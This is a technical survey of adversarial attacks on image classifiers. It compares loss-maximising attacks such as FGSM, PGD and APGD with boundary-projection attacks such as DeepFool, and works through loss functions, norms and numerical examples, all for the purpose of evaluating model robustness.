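# Loss-maximising and geometry-based adversarial attacks on neural networks

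## Two ways to state the attacker's problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Much of the research concerns neural networks that sort images into categories. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale", then labels "turtle" after a faint change to its pixels. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such changes. Researchers use attacks to measure how robust a model is, and they train models on the resulting examples to try to make the models harder to fool.

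Throughout the literature, some attacks limit the size of the change to the input and maximise the model's loss within that limit, while others look for the smallest change that causes an error. The two approaches are equivalent for a very simple classifier but can give different results for a neural network. The terminology is confusing and needs some care.

### Classifiers, boundaries and norms

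A classifier takes an input x and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. With C classes, the logits are f₁(x) to f_C(x), and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. An image is represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions with one label each, and the decision boundary is the surface between them. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, define the boundary as the set of points where two logits are equal and no other logit is higher. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define it for a pair of classes as all points where the two logits are equal. This second definition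 can include points where a third class has a higher logit, and crossing the boundary there does not change the predicted label.

The boundary lies close to ordinary images in many directions. Paiton and colleagues took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the nearest boundary point to each, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on through dozens of directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly. The changes to the image became visible only past about the fiftieth direction on an ordinary network, compared with about the twentieth on a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated during the training itself).

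The change to the input is called the perturbation, written δ. Whether it is "small" depends on the norm used to measure it, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the norm. The l0 norm counts how many values changed, the l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) compared the set of perturbations within an l-infinity limit with the set within an l2 limit, choosing the limits so that both sets had the same volume (about 0.03 and 0.8 respectively for CIFAR-10). The sets mostly overlap in two dimensions but are mostly disjoint in the number of dimensions an image has. On an undefended network, l2 attacks produced perturbations with an average l2 length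 of 0.83, but their largest change to a single value averaged 0.075, more than twice the l-infinity limit. The l-infinity attacks produced perturbations with an average l2 length of 1.40, well above the l2 limit of 0.8.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge, and slides by Vassilev for the institute add a grey-box level between white-box and black-box. In the most restricted black-box attacks, called label-only, the attacker sees the predicted label but no scores. White-box access is the natural setting for comparing the two searches because it gives the attacker the same information in both.

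### The two problems

Let y be the correct label, L a loss function that grows as the model does worse on y, and ε the largest perturbation that the attacker may use. The fixed-budget problem is:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The minimum-norm problem swaps the objective and the constraint:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to fᵢ(x + δ) ≥ f_y(x + δ) for some wrong class i

Here p denotes the norm, and in both problems x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Both problems are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call them the max-loss and min-radius forms and note that the second is older. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call the corresponding attacks FixedBudget and MinNorm. They also reverse the sign of the loss, so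 their fixed-budget attacks minimise it, but the problem is the same.

The choice of loss matters because some losses track misclassification more closely than others. The logit margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class, and it can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. Suppose one perturbation leaves the probabilities at 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others, while another leaves them at 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 and 0 for the others. The first has the higher cross-entropy, but only the second changes the label. Paiton and colleagues use cross-entropy in their search, and for this reason they impose misclassification as a separate constraint.

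With the margin as the loss and a perfect solver, the two problems would give the same information, because for any classifier the smallest ε at which the best achievable margin reaches zero is the minimum distance. But nobody has a perfect solver for large networks. The fixed-budget objective has many local maxima, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that the minimum-norm problem is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers. Practical attacks are heuristics that can overestimate a model's robustness but not underestimate it. An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor, and a successful perturbation gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance.

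A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image at the chosen ε, and the share of test images still classified correctly is the model's robust accuracy at that ε. A minimum-norm attack instead returns a distance for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use these distances to compute robust accuracy at every ε by counting the images whose distance exceeds it. One run therefore yields the whole robustness curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each point. A fixed-budget attack can still be used to find a distance for each image. Cinà and colleagues double or halve ε until they have bracketed the image's threshold, then narrow the bracket by binary search.

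### Where the two agree

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, which picks one class when f is positive and the other when f is negative. Its decision boundary is the hyperplane where f(x) = 0. Take f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the input (3, 4), ignoring the limits on pixel values, and suppose the positive class is correct. The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

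An attacker who maximises the loss wants to make this score as low as possible, while one who minimises the perturbation wants the smallest change that brings it to zero. Both need the change that lowers 3x₁ + 4x₂ the most for its size, which depends on the norm used to measure size.

In l2, the best move is directly opposite the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 5, and the boundary is 20/5 = 4 away, at the point (0.6, 0.8). In l-infinity, each coordinate can change by up to ε, so the attacker should change both by the full amount. That lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the distance is 20/7, about 2.86. This move uses only the sign of each weight. A sign-gradient step of size 3 succeeds because it reaches (0, 1), where the score is −1, while a step of size 2.5 fails because it only reaches (0.5, 1.5), where the score is 2.5. In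 l1, the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker should change only the coordinate with the larger weight, which gives a distance of 20/4 = 5.

The three divisors, 5, 7 and 4, are the l2, l1 and l-infinity norms of the vector w = (3, 4). Each is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. If the perturbation is measured by ‖δ‖ₚ, the dual norm is ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and it gives the most that the score can change per unit of perturbation size. So l2 is its own dual, and l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other. The lowest score within a budget ε is f(x) − ε‖w‖_q, and the distance to the boundary is f(x)/‖w‖_q. The fixed-budget attack therefore crosses the boundary exactly when ε exceeds the minimum distance, and both attacks move the input in the same direction.

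The l-infinity case also explains why classifiers with high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a sign step of size ε shifts the classifier's score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The perturbation's l-infinity size stays at ε however large n becomes. They trained a linear model (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. A sign step of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error to 99%. For such a model, their fast gradient sign method, which takes a single sign step, finds the most damaging l-infinity perturbation exactly.

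With more than two classes, the two searches can lead to different wrong classes, even for a linear classifier. Each wrong class has its own flat boundary, at a distance equal to the gap between its logit and the correct class's, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. Suppose class A trails the correct class by 2 and can gain 1 per unit of perturbation, while class B trails by 6 and can gain 2. Boundary A is 2 away and boundary B is 3 away, so the shortest route leads to A. At a budget of 5, however, A can lead by 3 and B by 4, so an attack that maximises the margin moves towards B. Both attacks succeed, and the smallest budget that allows success is still 2.

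In a neural network, gradients replace the weights, and they change from point to point. The formula that was exact for a linear model is now only a local estimate, so the attacker has to take repeated steps.

### What an attack seeks and how it steps

Attacks differ in their aim and in how they compute each step, and these two differences are easy to confuse. The aim can be either the highest loss within a budget or the shortest distance to an error. To compute a step, an attack can follow the gradient of a loss function, with a step length set by the user or a schedule. Or it can use boundary projection, which replaces the boundary with a flat approximation and moves to the nearest point on it. The distance formula above then gives the step length, with differences between logit gradients in place of the weights.

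The answers combine as follows for the better-known attacks.

| Attack | What it seeks | How it computes a step |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, PGD, APGD | Highest loss within ε | Loss gradient |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | Smallest perturbation | Gradient of the perturbation's size plus a weighted loss |
| DDN, FMN | Smallest perturbation | Loss gradient, under a size limit that adapts |
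| DeepFool, SuperDeepFool, FAB | Smallest perturbation | Boundary projection |
| HopSkipJump, GeoDA | Smallest perturbation | Direction of the boundary, estimated from labels |

PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly takes small steps along the loss gradient and projects the result back inside the budget. APGD is a version that sets its own step sizes. Published taxonomies mostly sort attacks by whether they fix the budget or minimise the norm. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), for example, groups Carlini and Wagner's attack, DDN, FMN and FAB as minimum-norm attacks, although only FAB steps by projecting onto an approximate boundary. The table has no fixed-budget attack that uses boundary projection. All seven fixed-budget attacks that Cinà and colleagues list follow a loss gradient instead.

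*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (FMN; Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) shows that a minimum-norm attack needs little geometry. The attack moves the perturbation along the gradient of the logit margin and keeps it within a size limit, which shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. This is very nearly a fixed-budget attack with a changing budget. It uses the linear case only until it finds a first adversarial example, setting the limit to the margin divided by the gradient's dual norm. In the worked example, the l-infinity version would immediately set the limit to 20/7.

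Two studies of the boundary itself mix these approaches in the same way, using steps from an ordinary loss to study its geometry. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume (2026)* uses the fast gradient sign method, a fixed-budget attack, to get an upper bound on an image's distance from the boundary. The loss gradient caused trouble in networks trained long past their best test performance, where it was often zero to machine precision for points far from the boundary. Paiton and colleagues use a general-purpose solver to find boundary points by minimising the perturbation's size plus the reciprocal of the cross-entropy.

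Geometry-based attacks can also resemble loss-maximising ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues remark that DeepFool, with two classes, can be seen as gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size. This is a fair description, since in l2 its direction is the gradient of the margin. The geometry determines the length of the step and, with several classes, which boundary to aim for. That difference still seems enough to keep the categories separate, because poorly chosen step sizes are a common reason for attacks to fail.

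"Geometry-based" has a wide sense and a narrow one. The wide sense covers any attack that seeks the shortest distance to the boundary, which would include Carlini and Wagner's attack and FMN. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use something close to the narrow sense when they describe PGD and augmented Lagrangian methods as "oblivious to the geometric properties of models", although the Lagrangian attack they cite is a minimum-norm one. Work on black-box attacks uses the term differently. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) uses it for attacks that first find a point on the boundary and then use the boundary's shape to reduce the perturbation. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes both random-search methods and methods that estimate which way the boundary faces.

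From here on, "geometry-based" refers only to attacks that compute their steps from an estimate of the decision boundary's position and orientation. "Minimum-norm" describes only an attack's goal. DeepFool and FAB are both geometry-based and minimum-norm. Carlini and Wagner's attack, DDN and FMN are also minimum-norm, but they compute their steps using the gradient of a loss.

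## How loss-maximising attacks work

A loss-maximising attack needs a loss function to increase and a rule for taking steps. The early attacks all increased cross-entropy and differed only in how they took steps, but the choice of loss later turned out to matter more than the step rule.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original input, and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

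x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this rule by treating the loss as linear near x. This is only an approximation for neural networks, but the rule still caused many errors in them. With ε at 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits. With ε at 0.1, another misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images. That ε is large by current standards, as the usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is now 8/255, or about 0.03.

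*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced an iterated version, the basic iterative method, which recomputes the gradient after each small step because the gradient changes as the input moves. Each step changes every pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale, then clips the result so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so an ε of 8 allowed ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the allowed region.

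Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure with a random starting point. In the l-infinity form that Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, write out, it is:

x₀ = x + random noise, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the input to the nearest point within the budget. A further clip keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. In l-infinity, the projection treats each pixel separately. If the budget is 8/255 and a pixel has already moved by 7/255, another step of 2/255 in the same direction brings the total change to 9/255, and the projection reduces it to 8/255. In l2, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

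This procedure also works without a classification loss. Petrov and Kwiatkowska attacked image encoders, which output a list of features rather than a label, by maximising the distance between the features of the original image and those of the altered one.

The random start matters because the loss has many local maxima, and a single run finds only one of them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) examined these maxima on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, using up to 100,000 restarts. The maxima were far apart, and the loss dipped along the straight line between them, but their loss values were very similar. Another restart is therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss, but it could still change the predicted label, because two points with the same cross-entropy can be classified differently.

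### Step sizes and cycles

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make it weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for classifiers of cybersecurity data. PGD did less damage than FGSM with steps of 0.01, and overtook it only with steps of 0.05 or more. Part of the risk is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1, even if the budget allows more.

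A sign step moves each value by exactly α, so when α is large the attack can overshoot a maximum, turn round and overshoot it again. Doldo, Everett and colleagues found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) that PGD often ends up in such loops at the edge of the allowed region. The simplest loop alternates between two points. After PGD's random start, the current point alone determines each step, so once the attack returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same path forever.

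Doldo and colleagues therefore stop the attack at the first repeated point, since stopping there cannot change the result. On twelve defended models with a limit of 1,000 steps per image, this saved up to 96% of the steps, but less than 2% on two of the models. When PGD fooled a model, it typically needed only two or three steps, so nearly all of the computation in a standard evaluation goes to images on which PGD fails.

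### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed Auto-PGD (APGD) to remove the choice of step size. The user sets only the number of steps, N. Each update takes an ordinary projected step to a provisional point u and then mixes in some of the previous movement. In l-infinity, with step size η:

uₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

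xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(uₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

The second term in the last line is momentum, which damps reversals. If a pixel has just moved by +1 and the new step would move it by −1, it instead moves by −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5.

The step size starts at 2ε, which is the full width of a pixel's allowed range. APGD then reviews it at fixed checkpoints. For N = 100 these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the reviews become more frequent towards the end. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

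- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

For example, the attack keeps its initial step size at step 22 only if it raised the loss on at least 17 of its first 22 steps. The second condition is needed because an attack that repeatedly raises the loss for three steps and loses the gain on the fourth can pass the 75% test without ever reaching a new best value.

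When APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to search around the best point found instead of the current one. If the step size halves at every checkpoint up to step 93, it ends up at ε/64.

The checkpoints scale with N, so a longer run explores for more steps before it settles. Croce and Hein compared APGD with momentum PGD at seven fixed step sizes, on four defended models. APGD reached a higher cross-entropy at every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps, while the fixed-step runs levelled off early. APGD's loss rose more slowly in the longer runs but finished higher. Stopping a 1,000-step run at step 100 therefore gives a weaker attack than a run with a budget of 100 steps.

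### Three loss functions

Write f_y for the logit of the correct class, f_max for the highest logit among the wrong classes, and p_y for the probability that the model gives the correct class. The three most common losses are:

- **Cross-entropy:** −log p_y = −f_y + log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)
- **Logit margin:** f_max − f_y
- **Difference of logits ratio (DLR):** (f_max − f_y) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎)

In the last formula, f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits across all classes. Papers often call the logit margin the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Croce and Hein introduced DLR because multiplying every logit by the same constant doesn't change the predicted label but can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. DLR avoids this problem because the constant cancels out of the ratio. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the correct class has the highest logit, and it is positive only if the attack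 has succeeded.

The gradients show how differently these losses steer an attack. For cross-entropy, the gradient is

Σ pᵢ∇fᵢ − (1 − p_y)∇f_y, summing over the wrong classes i.

Following the gradient of the cross-entropy loss raises each wrong logit with a weight equal to that class's probability, and lowers the correct logit with weight 1 − p_y. When the model is very confident in the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and all of these weights are close to 0. The computer may round them to exactly 0, in which case an attack that uses the sign of the gradient leaves the pixels unchanged. The gradient of the margin, ∇f_max − ∇f_y, where f_max is the largest wrong logit, has no such weights, but it considers only one rival class at a time.

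A targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, has the opposite problem. It minimises the cross-entropy of the target label, and Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) show in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that the gradient of this loss is strong at the start and fades only when the model is already confident in the target. They also found a drawback to using the sign of the gradient. When they compared three attacks with the same amount of perturbation on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the iterated sign attack needed the most iterations.

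Choosing better steps does not help an attack when the gradient has vanished. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of voting systems, attacked ResNet-20, a small network, with PGD, a momentum attack and APGD. All three used cross-entropy, and all three stopped making progress. With ε at 255/255 the attacker can replace the image completely, so robust accuracy should be zero, but one version of the network still had 16% robust accuracy under the momentum attack.

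### When a higher loss is not an error

Even a perfectly computed cross-entropy gradient can lead the attack to the wrong place. Take a classifier with three classes, where class 1 is correct and the logits for the original image are (2, 1, 1). Suppose that two different perturbations lead to the logits in the second and third rows:

| Logits | Predicted label | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
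| (2, 1, 1) | Correct | 0.55 | −1 | −1 |
| (1.5, 1.4, 1.4) | Correct | 1.03 | −0.1 | −1 |
| (1.5, 1.6, −1) | Wrong | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Cross-entropy is higher in the second row, where the attack has failed, than in the third, where it has succeeded. Both wrong classes start with a probability of 0.21, so the cross-entropy gradient gives them equal weight. Raising both is an efficient way to lower the correct class's probability, but the attack only needs one wrong class to overtake the correct one. The margin and DLR are both highest in the third row. However, DLR is −1 in both of the first two rows because the two wrong classes are tied, so it does not reflect the progress between them.

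If the cross-entropy is between log 2 (0.69) and log C, where C is the number of classes, the attack may have succeeded or failed. When an attack succeeds, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2. When it fails, the correct class has a probability of at least 1/C, so the cross-entropy is at most log C. This upper limit is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand.

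Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* to argue that the mismatch is a basic flaw in the usual formulation. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error rate, so minimising it in training pushes the error down. An attacker maximises it instead, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the error rises. The paper's own attack, BETA, maximises the margin against each wrong class separately and keeps the best result. With a perfect optimiser, it would find an error whenever one existed. It needs C − 1 searches for each image, which is manageable for ten classes but takes a great deal of computation for a thousand.

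These examples compare logits without showing that an attack would face such a choice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that one can, using a small classifier for which the maximisation can be solved by hand. The input is (0, −1) and the l2 budget is 0.8. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which leaves the predicted label correct. A perturbation with the highest margin is about (0.57, 0.57), which changes the label.

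Checking the predicted label after every step helps in practice, because it catches any misclassified input that the attack passes through on its way to a higher loss. Doldo and colleagues note that the PGD implementations in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) omit this check. The check does not help if the gradient never leads the attack near a misclassified input.

The mismatch also makes cross-entropy a poor way to compare models. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 networks by choosing from the same set of candidate inputs to maximise either cross-entropy or errors. One network had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than another. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the average cross-entropy of two adversarially trained models over 20 PGD steps. The final values were only 0.052 apart even though the models'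 robust accuracies differed, so the loss curves did not reliably show which model was more robust.

### How much the loss and the steps each contribute

Croce and Hein tested the three losses on 43 defended models, with l-infinity budgets. For each loss, they ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three step sizes, and compared them with APGD run for the same number of steps. The version of PGD that most often did best used momentum and a step size of ε/4. The table gives the models' average robust accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

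| Loss | Best standard PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from PGD to APGD lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, while switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points. The choice of loss clearly mattered more than the switch to APGD, at least on this set of models.

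On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR but never more than 5 points better, which is the main argument for DLR. APGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models when using cross-entropy, 37 when using the margin loss and 35 when using DLR. Most of the exceptions were models with misleading gradients, where the crudest step size, 2ε, worked best. On models trained for l2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

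### Newer losses and step rules

Later work has mostly tried to combine the strengths of cross-entropy and the margin. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the margin between probabilities instead of logits, p_max − p_y, where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class and p_y is the probability of the correct class. This margin is still positive only when the attack has succeeded, but every logit now affects its value. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that moves the input away from the correct class and one that moves it towards the most probable wrong class.

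On 29 leading defended models, this loss left lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR. The gain over the best of those was small on CIFAR-10, usually around 0.2 points, and averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet. With PGD steps, DLR beat cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR models but lost to it on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models. The ImageNet result complicates the case against cross-entropy, because the range in which cross-entropy is ambiguous is far wider with ImageNet's thousand classes. A plausible explanation is that DLR uses only three logits, which ignores too many possible rivals when there are so many classes.

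Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy and try to fix its numerical errors. Their loss, T-MIFPE, multiplies the logits by t/Δ before computing cross-entropy, where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits. At each step, they choose t to maximise the weight on the gradient of that gap, so that rounding errors are small by comparison. An earlier version set t to 1. For the logits (2, 1, 1), the best t is about 1.46, which raises the weight from 0.42 at t = 1 to 0.46.

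The measured gains were also small. In 100-step attacks on 15 CIFAR-10 models with an l-infinity budget, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with t = 1. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points on all but one of the models. On the remaining model, cross-entropy left 79.12% robust accuracy and T-MIFPE left 40.12%, but the plain logit margin did just as well at 40.07%. Numerical error explains only part of why these attacks fall short. On one model, T-MIFPE left 47.05%, while AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that includes APGD and needs much more computation, left 39.76%.

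Researchers agree less about step rules. Doldo and colleagues claim that PGD is often stronger than APGD. With cross-entropy and 500 steps per image, their version of PGD left lower robust accuracy than APGD on five of seven CIFAR models, and the gap was more than 7 points on four of these. Gaps this large are hard to reconcile with the finding by Xie and colleagues that the two step rules were usually within half a point of each other when both used the same loss. On one network with a disputed result, APGD left 69.35% robust accuracy in the experiments by Doldo and colleagues, but a 100-step momentum attack by Yu and colleagues, also using cross-entropy, left 61.60%. The most likely explanation is a problem with those APGD runs, not with the algorithm. Still, APGD seems to have only a small advantage over well-tuned PGD on recent models.

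Xie and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both use a simpler schedule, which shrinks the step size from 2ε to almost zero along a cosine curve, regardless of the loss. The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection altogether. It finds the point in the allowed region where a linear approximation of the loss is highest, and moves part of the way towards it. In l-infinity, that point is the original image plus ε times the sign of the current gradient, so each step moves towards a new FGSM solution and stays within the allowed region. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) found that the basic version reduced accuracy more than PGD on all three types of model and both datasets tested. The basic version also beat two more elaborate versions of Frank–Wolfe, possibly because those changed too few pixels.

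## How attacks that project onto the boundary work

The three main white-box attacks that use boundary projection are DeepFool, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) and SuperDeepFool. DeepFool reaches the boundary quickly but often not at the nearest point, and the other two modify it to get closer to that point.

### The DeepFool step

Start with two classes and a single score f, which is positive for the original class. For a small change δ, the score is approximately

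f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives a flat approximation to the boundary. The shortest l2 move to it must lie along the gradient, because any sideways component would add length without changing the approximate score. So δ = −c∇f(x) for some number c, and substituting this into the equation gives c = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². The DeepFool step is therefore

x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²

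Each DeepFool step has length f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, the distance formula for a linear classifier with the gradient in place of the weights. DeepFool repeats the step from each new point until the label changes, then returns the total change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for finding a root, applied to one equation with many unknowns. According to Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, DeepFool typically fools leading image classifiers in fewer than four steps. The steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

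With more than two classes, each wrong class k has its own boundary with the original class y. Write gₖ = fₖ − f_y for the gap between their logits, which is negative until k overtakes y, and wₖ = ∇fₖ − ∇f_y for the gradient of that gap. The same derivation puts the flat approximation to boundary k at a distance of |gₖ|/‖wₖ‖. DeepFool computes this distance for every wrong class, picks the class m with the smallest one, and moves to

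x′ = x + |g_m| w_m/‖w_m‖²

The sign is now positive because the attack raises g_m, whereas before it lowered f. DeepFool chooses the class again at each step, so it can start towards one class and end up in another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy procedure may not find the smallest perturbation.

In the original experiments, DeepFool's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times smaller than FGSM's on four small networks, and 13 to 25 times smaller on two ImageNet networks. This comparison favours DeepFool because the researchers measured size in l2, although FGSM is an l-infinity attack, and gave FGSM one ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. An older attack, which solved a series of optimisation problems, produced perturbations much closer in size to DeepFool's. On one digit classifier, they averaged 0.25 of the image's l2 norm, compared with 0.20 for DeepFool.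 DeepFool's main advantage over that attack was speed, since it took 110 milliseconds per image and the older attack took more than four seconds.

### A worked example

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − 1, with positive f as the original class, and start from (3, 2). The boundary is the curve x₁x₂ = 1, and the gradient at any point is (x₂, x₁). At the start, f = 5 and the gradient is (2, 3), whose squared length is 13. The first step therefore leads to

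(3, 2) − (5/13)(2, 3) = (2.231, 0.846)

The score there is 2.231 × 0.846 − 1 = 0.888, so the label has not changed and DeepFool takes another step.

| Steps taken | Point | f | Gradient | Length of next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2) | 5 | (2, 3) | 1.387 |
| 1 | (2.231, 0.846) | 0.888 | (0.846, 2.231) | 0.372 |
| 2 | (2.099, 0.498) | 0.046 | (0.498, 2.099) | 0.021 |
| 3 | (2.094, 0.478) | 0.0001 | (0.478, 2.094) | under 0.0001 |

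The total change is (−0.906, −1.522), and its length is √(0.821 + 2.318) = 1.772. Every step here falls slightly short of the boundary, so DeepFool would need the extra 2% to change the label, which brings the length to 1.807.

The true nearest point can be found directly. The line from (3, 2) to that point must run along the gradient there, so (x₁ − 3, x₂ − 2) must be a multiple of (x₂, x₁), which means that x₁(x₁ − 3) = x₂(x₂ − 2). Substituting x₂ = 1/x₁ gives

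x₁⁴ − 3x₁³ + 2x₁ − 1 = 0

The only positive solution is x₁ = 2.789, so the nearest point is (2.789, 0.359). Its distance from (3, 2) is √(0.045 + 2.694) = 1.655. DeepFool's perturbation is 7% longer than this distance, even without the extra 2%.

### Where DeepFool goes wrong

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues start from two properties of the smallest l2 perturbation:

- It ends on the decision boundary. If it ended beyond the boundary, a shorter version of the same perturbation would already reach it.
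- It is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it ends. If it were not, sliding the end point along the boundary would bring it closer to the original.

The smallest perturbation only has to be perpendicular to the boundary where the boundary is smooth and the limits on pixel values don't interfere. A perturbation that reaches the boundary at a right angle isn't always the smallest, because it may meet a more distant part of the boundary.

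DeepFool's perturbation is often not perpendicular to the boundary because it is a sum of steps in different directions. In the worked example, the first step follows the gradient at (3, 2) and covers most of the distance. The gradient has changed direction by the time DeepFool reaches the boundary, but the attack never corrects the first step, so the final perturbation is about 18 degrees from the perpendicular.

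DeepFool can also go too far, because it stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, even if that point is well past the boundary. Suppose f is the same, but the original class is now the one where f is negative, and the attack starts from (0.5, 0.5). The score there is −0.75 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so the step is (0.75, 0.75). It leads to (1.25, 1.25), where the score is 0.56 and the label has changed. The step is in the direction of the nearest boundary point, (1, 1), but its length is 1.06 and that point is only 0.71 away, so the perturbation is 50% longer than necessary.

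Real networks show the same problem. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues took DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 network and gradually shrank them. The attack's success rate dropped sharply only once the perturbations were down to about 90% of their original length. If the perturbations had ended on the boundary, almost any shrinking would have restored the original labels.

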